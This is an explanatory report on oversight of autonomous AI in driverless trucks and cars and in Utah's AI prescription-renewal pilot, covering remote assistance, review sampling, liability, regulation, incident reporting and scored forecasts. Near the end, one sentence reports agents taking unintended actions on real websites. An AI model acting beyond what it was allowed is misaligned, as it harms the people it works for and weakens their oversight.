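When nobody is in the driver's seat, people can help the vehicle only remotely. Before 2026, companies had disclosed little about how this remote assistance worked. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about it to seven companies. Only one of them, Aurora, specialises in trucks. The others, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, mostly carry passengers, but their vehicles request remote help in much the same way.

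A vehicle sends a request when it meets something its software can't interpret with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure. A remote worker sees the camera pictures and answers a question, approves the vehicle's plan or suggests a path. The software then checks whether it can follow the advice safely and may reject it. Waymo says in its letter that workers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer comes. Some requests aren't about driving, such as those to check whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

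Aurora (2026) told Markey that its remote staff can only give information or advice and can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to pull off the motorway by itself. The staff work 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, remote staff take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, excluding the time a person needs to think.

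| Company | The most a remote worker may do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | 100 to 140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort | Not given |
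| Waymo | Suggest a path; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour | 150 from the United States, 250 from the Philippines |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 at worst |

Markey's office considers some of these delays dangerous, citing research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving unsafe. Delay matters less when a person only advises the vehicle, because the vehicle keeps driving itself while it waits and the delay is much shorter than the time the person needs to think. Waymo said it had never used its tool for moving a stopped car outside training.

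Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives the best figures on how many vehicles one person covers. About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Not every car is on the road at once, so each worker must cover fewer than 43 cars in use. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, so even if they never paused, they could give each of the fleet's 400,000 weekly trips less than two minutes of attention on average. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

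Waymo can operate with so few people because they respond to requests from the cars instead of watching them. This arrangement is called escalation. If a car classifies a flooded road as merely wet with high confidence, it won't send a request, and no one will be watching to catch the error.

The human supervisor can also make the mistake. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

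Every company had assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice. Software can check whether a suggested path is clear of people and other vehicles, but it is harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it sent to a worker because its own answer was uncertain. Markey's office connected the case with Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines who don't have American driving licences, but the worker who gave the wrong answer was in the United States.

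All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help, and several called the figure a trade secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a truck does so once a month or ten times a trip. TÜV SÜD, which also audited Aurora, checked Waymo's remote assistance against an industry guideline in 2025, but Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for such work. Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

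### What a spot check misses

Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 prescriptions, ten of them contain an error, and a doctor afterwards checks 100 at random. On average the sample will contain one of the errors. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance that the doctor sees none of them is about

0.9^10 = 0.35

Even a perfect reviewer would therefore find nothing wrong in more than a third of such reviews. If the doctor checked only 5 per cent, the lowest rate that Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows in its final stage, the chance of seeing no errors would rise to 60 per cent. The doctor would have to check about 260 of the 1,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

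If the doctor notices only 30 per cent of the errors in front of them, as in the study of patient messages, each error has a 3 per cent chance of being found. The chance of finding none of ten errors is then 0.97^10, or 74 per cent.

Delay makes this worse when the errors share a cause. Suppose the 1,000 prescriptions are one week's work and a software fault keeps producing ten bad ones a week, until a reviewer finds one and the company corrects them all. If *r* is the number of bad prescriptions a day and *T* is the number of days before discovery, then *rT* patients have been taking the wrong drug for an average of *T*/2 days each. The total exposure, in patient-days, is

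rT × T/2 = rT²/2

If the error is discovered after a week, patients will have received 35 patient-days of wrong treatment, compared with 560 if it is discovered after four weeks. The total is sixteen times as large after a delay four times as long because more patients receive the wrong drug and the first of them take it for longer.

The next table gives the average exposure before discovery for a 10 per cent sample, allowing for reviews that find nothing.

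| When the review takes place | Reviewer notices every error | Reviewer notices 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 110 patient-days | 880 patient-days |
| Every four weeks | 590 patient-days | 1,460 patient-days |

A careful review every four weeks does better here than a careless one every week, but patient-days are only a rough measure of harm. A wrong acne cream might do little damage in a month, whereas a wrong dose of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed within days, before either review.

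### Directing reviewers to the right cases

People who favour more autonomy reply that human review is a poor standard of safety because doctors make many mistakes without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 12 million American adults a year, or 5 per cent of those who see a doctor outside hospital, receive a wrong or missed diagnosis. A person may also make the software's results worse. In the trial in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' scores, they scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists other comparisons in which AI did better than doctors, including at diagnosing complex cases and choosing tests economically.

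Most of that evidence comes from written or simulated cases, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Even when software scores higher than doctors on average, a doctor could still catch some of its errors. But the argument about the time that checking takes is strong. Careful checking can use up the time that AI saves, as some companies told Anthropic's economists, and the experiments suggest that quick checking would let many errors through.

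Advocates of autonomy prefer escalation, in which a person reviews only the cases flagged as doubtful. If 1,000 prescriptions contain ten errors, and a rule flags 100 prescriptions that contain six of them, a doctor who reviews those 100 will see six errors. A random sample of the same size would contain one on average. The doctor still needs to review a small random sample of the unflagged prescriptions to find the kinds of errors that the rule doesn't recognise.

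The best evidence for this approach comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, compared usual practice, where two radiologists read every mammogram, with a system where AI first scored the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the screen. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screenings, a sign of what the readers had missed, were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

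MASAI is far larger than any of the automation-bias trials, and it measured what happened to real patients. It supports giving risky cases more human attention, but it doesn't show that people can stop looking at the others, because at least one radiologist still read every image.

Warnings can make reviewers more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI reviewed six cases with AI advice, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, calculated from ratings by three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial can't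 show how much each contributed. Errors that all the models share would presumably still be rated green.

Simpler warnings may help as well. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played clinicians who classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. The evidence is weaker for explaining the AI's reasoning, which people often propose as a safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong answer.

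## Who is answerable: laws, waivers and incident records

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain to the state that licensed the doctor and claim against the doctor's insurance. When a truck driver causes a crash, the police know whom to question, and the haulage company usually has to pay. If software replaces the doctor or the driver, someone else has to take on these responsibilities. By December 2026, some American states had largely settled who that was for trucks, but the question remained open in medicine.

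### Devices, doctors and the gap between them

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including software, and the states license the people who practise medicine. The autonomous eye test for diabetic retinopathy fitted this system easily because the FDA could compare a fixed product with expert graders on one disease, and a doctor still decided on any treatment. Doctronic's chatbot fits less easily because it does a doctor's work, interviewing patients and renewing their prescriptions, but state boards have no exam for software and no licence to revoke.

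For *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice*, researchers interviewed 12 pharmacy regulators in Canada and the United States. The regulators took an interest in AI when a pharmacist was involved, but not when it worked alone. One said they "can't be in the business of regulating machines, only regulating people".

Utah and Doctronic regard prescribing as the practice of medicine, which would make it a matter for the state. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that the software is also a device under the FDA's own guidance. Congress exempted some medical software from the device rules in 2016, provided it advises a professional who can independently check the basis for its advice. The FDA's January 2026 guidance still depends partly on that condition, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled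 Medical Devices*. The exemption is very unlikely to cover software that sends a renewal to the pharmacy before any doctor has read it.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article as saying that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device" but that nothing would happen unless the FDA acted. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that neither the federal nor the state checks were in use (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*).

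*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) describes a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would let AI systems prescribe without a person's approval if states agreed. The paper treats the bill as a sign that current law is at least unsettled. That is fairly weak evidence, since legislators also write bills to confirm what they think the law already allows. The bill was still in committee in April 2026.

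### The FDA's position

An FDA spokesperson said in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission.

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency asked for comments on how to assess these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It is considering rating each device by its autonomy and by the harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that prescribing is one of the FDA's examples of fully autonomous action. The agency is also considering an assessment modelled on how hospitals check doctors'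 credentials.

A third idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring later. A good argument for this is that trials large enough to detect rare harms would need tens of thousands of patients. But monitoring works only if somebody notices the harm and reports it.

None of this is binding. Rick Abramson, who leads the FDA's digital health centre, has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance. The FDA has given two generative AI products a status that speeds up its review, though neither has permission to go on sale. Both assist radiologists by drafting X-ray reports for them to check.

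Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. Hospital and doctor groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for how safely their products perform, arguing that developers are best placed to test them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

### What Utah agreed not to enforce

In an October 2025 agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce certain laws while Doctronic kept to the terms. The most important is the ban on practising without a licence. The division did not give Doctronic's software a medical licence, and set the ban aside only for renewing prescriptions for drugs on the agreed list.

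The division also relaxed its rules for online care. Doctronic's software counts as meeting several of them if it follows the interview and escalation steps in the company's own proposal. Unlike an online doctor, it does not have to create, keep or make available a medical record for each patient.

Each renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. Under a further clause, the division will not discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. In the final stage, doctors review only a sample of renewals, so the named doctor may never see the case and faces no discipline for that.

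The agreement Doctronic signed doesn't match the state's public account. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that named clinicians are responsible for what the AI does and that the licensing standards for them are "untouched". That may be true of other agreements.

The agreement leaves federal law, privacy law and patients' right to sue in place. Either side can end it at any time, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state offices that arise from its work.

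### The medical board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, was not consulted before the launch. Its chair, the family doctor Alan Smith, said the members learned of the pilot from the news. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. At a meeting in March, several members had said the pilot amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

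The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the service already met the normal standard of care. They said medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they suggested that the members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

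The reply reasonably addressed patients' safety in April. It didn't address the board's main objection, which was about the later stages, when the software would send renewals without a doctor's approval. The officials offered monthly reports and promised to proceed to those stages only if the results were good, but the board has no power to stop them from proceeding.

Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in a letter of 13 May. The state has since made some concessions. It took flecainide and the headache drug butalbital off the list, and changed the rule for leaving the first stage from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each drug group, which is why accounts of the pilot differ. The board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly and comments on new proposals.

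### Who would pay for a mistake

Suppose Doctronic has reached the final stage, and its software renews lisinopril for the patient in the earlier example, who also takes spironolactone. The patient's potassium rises, and they are hospitalized with an abnormal heartbeat.

The patient could claim against Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance. But in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues point to the terms of service that the patient accepted. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the terms deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, limit damages and send disputes to individual arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case.

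A claim against the named doctor could also be difficult, because malpractice law normally requires a doctor–patient relationship. The doctor who first prescribed the lisinopril may not know about the renewal. Board members asked whether doctors could opt out of the program, and Zach Boyd, the head of the AI office, said the choice belonged to patients. The pharmacist could be at fault for missing the combination, but would probably argue that doctors often prescribe the two drugs together and monitor the patient's blood.

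The patient would also need evidence of what the chatbot had asked. That evidence should exist, because Doctronic promised the state that it would log every decision, but the waiver removes the usual duty to give patients their record. Federal privacy law may still let patients see what the company has kept. Without the log, it would be hard to show whether the software had failed to ask about new drugs or the patient had forgotten to mention one.

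Escalation might not have protected this patient either. Public documents don't show that the software can access laboratory results, and Jaiswal and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see".

Utah's officials say in published answers that patients keep all their legal remedies. They also say that participating companies must have insurance for AI-related harm or set aside their own money, and may not broadly disclaim liability. The agreement of October 2025 contains neither requirement, and the changes to it that the office lists don't mention them. The office may have added them elsewhere. If it hasn't, the patient in this example is relying on insurance that Doctronic chose to buy.

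In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026), a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, views the pilot more favourably than Jaiswal's group but shares the concern about liability. Mello writes that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", since many patients struggle to see a doctor for a renewal and doctors often handle renewals unpaid. But Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* lists Mello's reservations, including that the state had planned no independent evaluation and that patients who renew without a visit may miss preventive care.

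According to TechTarget, Mello also warns of "scope creep", where a company might substantially change its product after approval without the same scrutiny. Utah's programme as a whole has widened. Nine months after announcing a service limited to renewals, the state allowed AI to write first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. But that was a different company with its own agreement, and Doctronic's contract has become stricter.

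### The case for waivers and for licensing AI

Utah's AI office argues that most of the state's rules predate the technology, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. A temporary waiver lets officials collect evidence about whether to change the rule. The office also says it becomes less willing to test a product as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo.

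Patients do need easier renewals. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a report that 24 of Utah's 29 counties lack enough primary-care doctors in at least part of the county. Someone who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets, which is also dangerous. A fair test of the software would compare it with the care these patients get now, including cases where they get none.

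The argument about evidence is weaker for the first stage. A doctor could probably have approved renewals drafted by AI under ordinary law, so the state could have studied how often the doctor and the AI agreed before waiving anything. Bressman similarly told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The state needs a waiver only to learn what happens when doctors stop approving renewals, and no data on that existed as of August 2026.

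The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants a permanent arrangement instead. Under its model bill, described in *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a state would license AI systems as providers of care. A new system would spend two years on a provisional licence under strict supervision. Its owner would have to carry malpractice insurance and post a bond. The state would have to decide on each application within 90 days.

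The licence would specify how much the AI may do. At the lowest level it could only give information, and at the highest it could diagnose, treat or prescribe independently. The AI would need the highest level to renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets without a doctor's approval, even though high blood pressure is chronic and seldom urgent.

Compulsory insurance would give patients a clearer source of compensation than Utah's agreement with Doctronic does. But the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a two-thirds vote of the licensing board to restrict what AI may do. On a board of nine, four members could block a restriction that the other five considered necessary for safety.

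Lawmakers in several states have introduced bills based on this model. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, for example, would create a board of autonomous medical practice. Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, say the model would weaken protections for patients. Adam Meier, Cicero's health policy director, attributes the resistance mainly to fears about jobs. Unions do have an interest in protecting jobs, but that doesn't explain the objections from researchers who want AI licensed.

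Bressman and his colleagues propose licensing clinical AI systems under national standards, similar to those that medical schools and examiners adopted after a 1910 report exposed how uneven doctors' training was. Under their plan, as Penn LDI summarises it, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence, and developers would become liable as it gained autonomy. That seems the fairest division, because a doctor who no longer sees the cases can't prevent the mistakes.

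### Three triangles behind a stopped truck

American truck regulations also depend on a person being present. If a truck breaks down on a motorway, federal rules require the driver to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. One goes within 10 feet of the truck, and the others go 100 and 200 feet behind it. A driverless truck can detect the fault and pull over, but it can't put out triangles.

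Without an exemption, a company would need staff close enough to do it. In ten minutes at 60 miles an hour, a crew can reach a truck up to ten miles away in either direction. Covering the roughly 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would take about 12 crews, and the 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix about 50. Paying those crews would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver.

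In January 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates haulage companies, refused in December 2024, saying that the companies had not shown the beacons to be as safe and that the request was too broad. Aurora challenged the refusal in court the following month. The agency granted a three-month waiver in October 2025, so Aurora was still relying on temporary permission at the end of the year.

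According to Financial Express, the exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 and is also open to other operators of Level 4 trucks once they notify the agency. The agency concluded that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as the existing devices. The exemption covers only the rules on warning devices and certain lamps.

A triangle 200 feet behind the truck gives a driver at 65 miles an hour about two seconds' notice before reaching the truck. A beacon on the truck doesn't mark a point further back, but it can start flashing at once and be visible from much further away, and nobody has to walk along the motorway to set it up.

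Aurora needed no federal approval for the software that drives its trucks, though it took almost four years to get a lasting answer about the warning triangles. American vehicle makers certify for themselves that they meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards tests how well software drives. The safety case described earlier is largely Aurora's own work. In medicine, by contrast, the FDA can demand evidence before sale, though it hasn't used that power on Doctronic.

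### State permits and a bill in Congress

Since 2017, Texas has held the owner of an automated driving system responsible under traffic law as the vehicle's operator, whether or not anyone is inside. The state did not require a special permit when Aurora started its driverless service there in 2025.

Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation before carrying goods or passengers without a human driver. The requirement took effect in 2026. A company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails. It must also give the emergency services a plan that explains how to contact its support staff, move the vehicle off the road and have it towed. The state can suspend an authorisation if a vehicle proves dangerous, but it relies mostly on the company's own statements when granting one.

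California long kept autonomous vehicles above 10,001 pounds off its public roads. The new rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed in 2025 admit heavy trucks in stages. They require 500,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before commercial service. Aurora's trucks had driven about 500,000 miles without a driver by October 2026, nearly 18 months after their launch. A separate California law, in force since July 2026, lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

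The companies would prefer one national law. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2025, would let Level 4 trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard and would override state rules that prevent this. It would also exempt the trucks from rules that make sense only for human drivers, such as limits on driving hours, and permanently allow beacons on the cab.

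The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association have raised concerns about lost jobs and weak oversight. The Teamsters have backed California bills to require a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck, but the governor vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Such a law would be more certain to protect jobs than to improve safety, because people quickly stop paying attention to a system that works well. The case for stronger oversight has more merit, since no government body tests the driving software before launch.

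### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is more general. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The law specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must choose supervisors with the necessary training and authority.

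This duty doesn't ban autonomous operation. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a hospital could let software issue reports on normal X-rays if staff monitored its work and could switch it off. But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors a supervisor must catch. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor with full authority to intervene, and that doctor could still miss most of the errors, as doctors did in several of the experiments described above.

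The duty was due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed it that year. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. ChestLink, the X-ray software, would probably be in the later group. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

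Driverless trucks mostly fall outside Article 14, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate legislation. The EU's approval rules require an official assessment before an automated vehicle goes on the road, which Aurora didn't need in Texas.

### Which incidents get reported

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The order applies regardless of who was at fault, so it covers crashes that Aurora would not count as "attributed" to its system.

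The truckers' association was still right that much reporting is voluntary. Companies don't have to include the miles they drove, so a crash rate can't be calculated from the reports alone. Companies can also ask the government to withhold details as trade secrets. They don't have to report near misses. When a Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer, it hit nobody, so the order required no crash report.

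Makers of FDA-regulated devices must normally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days of learning about them. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined these reports and found 943 for 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concerned a handful of products. The other devices may have few reports because they are very safe, but it is at least as likely that nobody recognised the harm. If software misses early eye damage, the patient may not lose any sight until years later, and may not connect the loss to the test.

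The FDA's reporting duty applies only to products that legally count as devices. If Doctronic's service is purely the practice of medicine, the duty doesn't apply, and the state depends on its own agreement for reports.

| | Driverless vehicles | FDA-regulated devices | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Crashes, whoever was at fault | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | Complaints and harm it learns about |
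| Deadline | Five days or monthly | Usually 30 days | None set for harm; monthly general report |
| Amount of use | Not required | Not usually included | Numbers of renewals accepted and refused |
| Likely to be missed | Near misses | Harm that nobody links to the device | Harm that nobody tells the company about |

Unlike the vehicle reports, Utah's monthly reports show how often people use the system. Crash reports are better at capturing harm, since a crash usually leaves damage and a witness. Under Utah's tighter rules for the acne and pelvic-floor pilots, companies must report a severe reaction within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve every case. These rules still depend on someone connecting the reaction with the treatment. Phoning each patient a month later would find many more problems and wouldn't cost much at eight or nine requests a day.

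Outsiders learn about incidents involving office agents largely from companies' own disclosures. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites.

| Rule | What it assumes | What autonomy changes | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| State medical licensing | A licensed person makes each decision | The named doctor may never see the case | Utah waived enforcement; Iowa lawmakers proposed a licence for AI |
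| FDA device rules | A product has a defined use | A chatbot handles open-ended conversations and can act on them | The FDA published a discussion paper |
| Malpractice law | A doctor treats the patient and keeps a record | Several parties share the work, and patients may lack the record | Utah preserved the right to sue |
| Truck warning devices | A driver can put out triangles | Nobody is aboard | Five-year federal exemption for beacons |
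| Traffic law | A driver answers to the police | The seat is empty | Texas made the system's owner the operator; California sends notices to the manufacturer |
| EU human oversight | A trained person can catch mistakes and step in | People may miss errors or have too many cases to check | The EU postponed the duty to 2027 and 2028 |
| Incident reporting | Somebody notices the harm and its cause | Harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong drug may appear late | Crash reports are compulsory; Utah requires monthly reports |

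## How the forecasts compare with the record

Most forecasts about autonomous AI in 2025 were too vague to mark as right or wrong. Outsiders can score a forecast only if it gives a date, an observable event and a probability.

"AI agents will transform healthcare" can't be scored because it doesn't include a date, a probability or a specific event. A scorable forecast would be a 90 per cent probability that, on 31 December 2025, a company in Utah will be renewing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one first. Altman's sentence about the first agents joining the workforce is hard to prove wrong because he wrote "may" instead of giving a probability.

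The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual way of scoring such forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Doctors were still approving all of Doctronic's renewals at the end of 2025, so the 90 per cent forecast scores 0.81. A forecaster who had said 20 per cent would score 0.04.

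Researchers average many scores because a single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25. Someone who says 90 per cent ten times and is right seven times also averages 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81). Exaggerating worsens the expected score. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when *p* equals *q*.

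The wording of a forecast can affect its score as much as the probability it assigns. At the end of 2025, Aurora's trucks were driving themselves between Dallas and Houston with an observer in the driver's seat. A forecast that they would haul freight without anyone approving their movements was therefore correct, but a forecast that the driver's seat would be empty was wrong. If each had been given a probability of 90 per cent, the first would have a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.81, where lower is better.

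### What forecasters expected of 2025

TechInformed collected predictions for the year ahead from technology companies. Pascal Brier of Capgemini expected AI to manage tasks such as supply chains "without constant human oversight". Chris Royles of the data company Cloudera wrote that AI still fell short of human-level decisions but "next year that is set to change".

In November 2024, Deloitte predicted that 25 per cent of companies using generative AI would launch pilots or trial versions of agents in 2025, rising to 50 per cent in 2027. In Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* (2024), published a month later, the university's researchers mostly expected teams of AI agents to work under human guidance. The IBM specialists whom Belcic and Stryker interviewed in early 2025 were more doubtful.

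None of them gave a probability, so the table gives verdicts instead of scores.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, Capgemini | AI manages supply chains without constant oversight | Partly met | Agents sent quotes and entered orders alone, which is a small part of running a supply chain |
| Webb, Capgemini | Agents schedule appointments, monitor patients and give medication | Unscorable | No date |
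| Royles, Cloudera | AI reaches human-level decision-making in 2025 | Missed | The best agents failed most tasks in a simulated office |
| Deloitte | A quarter of companies using generative AI start agent pilots | Met | 62 per cent of McKinsey's respondents were at least experimenting |
| Landay, Stanford | Many more agents in research and industry | Met | Adoption grew, though he named no amount |
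| Landay, Stanford | Large models keep improving slowly | Missed | METR's time horizon grew about ninefold in a year |
| Zou, Stanford | A "significant shift" from single models to teams of agents | Unscorable | No measure of the shift |
| Shah, Stanford | Sharper attention to the clinical benefits of AI | Partly met | More tests with patients, but few measured their health afterwards |
| Danilevsky, IBM | People keep making the final decisions | Partly met | True of Utah's prescriptions, not of freight quotes |
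| Hay, IBM | Most organisations aren't ready for agents | Met | Few companies had expanded agents beyond a department or two |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. McKinsey's respondents weren't a representative sample of companies, but Deloitte's threshold was so low that a better survey would probably still support its forecast. Royles didn't define human-level decision-making, so a generous judge might call his forecast impossible to score.

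The forecasts that came true were modest. A company could count toward Deloitte's, for example, by testing an agent on last month's emails without letting it act on anything. Bolder forecasts tended to lack a date or a measure, so it is impossible to say how often they were wrong.

The IBM interviews have held up better than most of the predictions. Maryam Ashoori thought that agents could pick the right tool in simple cases but that the technology hadn't matured for harder ones. Danilevsky warned that an agent that works once won't necessarily work every time, and researchers found this when they ran the same benchmark tasks repeatedly. Chris Hay argued that the models of early 2025 were already good enough to build agents on, and that the obstacle was companies' own software, which mostly lacked the connections an agent needs. IBM sells tools for building agents, so its staff had no commercial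 reason to invent these doubts.

Two forecasts that the research firm Gartner made in June 2025 are still open. It predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. It also predicted that agents would make at least 15 per cent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Both could come true, since the surviving projects might make many of those decisions. The second forecast will be hard to check, however, because nobody counts day-to-day work decisions. Its starting figure of zero was already wrong if a freight quote counts as a decision, because C.H. Robinson's agents were sending quotes in 2024.

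### Radiologists, surgeons and truck drivers

The most famous failed forecast about medical AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

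The ten years ended in November 2026. Software can match or beat radiologists at some narrow tasks, such as recognising certain normal chest X-rays, but hospitals still employ radiologists and struggle to hire enough of them. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. If the programmes had taken Hinton's advice, the country would have had roughly a thousand fewer new radiologists a year from the early 2020s.

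Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original forecast also left out the other work radiologists do. A study of three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Even if software interpreted every image, a department with 100 radiologists would still have work for about 64.

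In the same year as Hinton's talk, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers about when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption. The median forecast was 2027 for driving a truck and 2053 for surgery.

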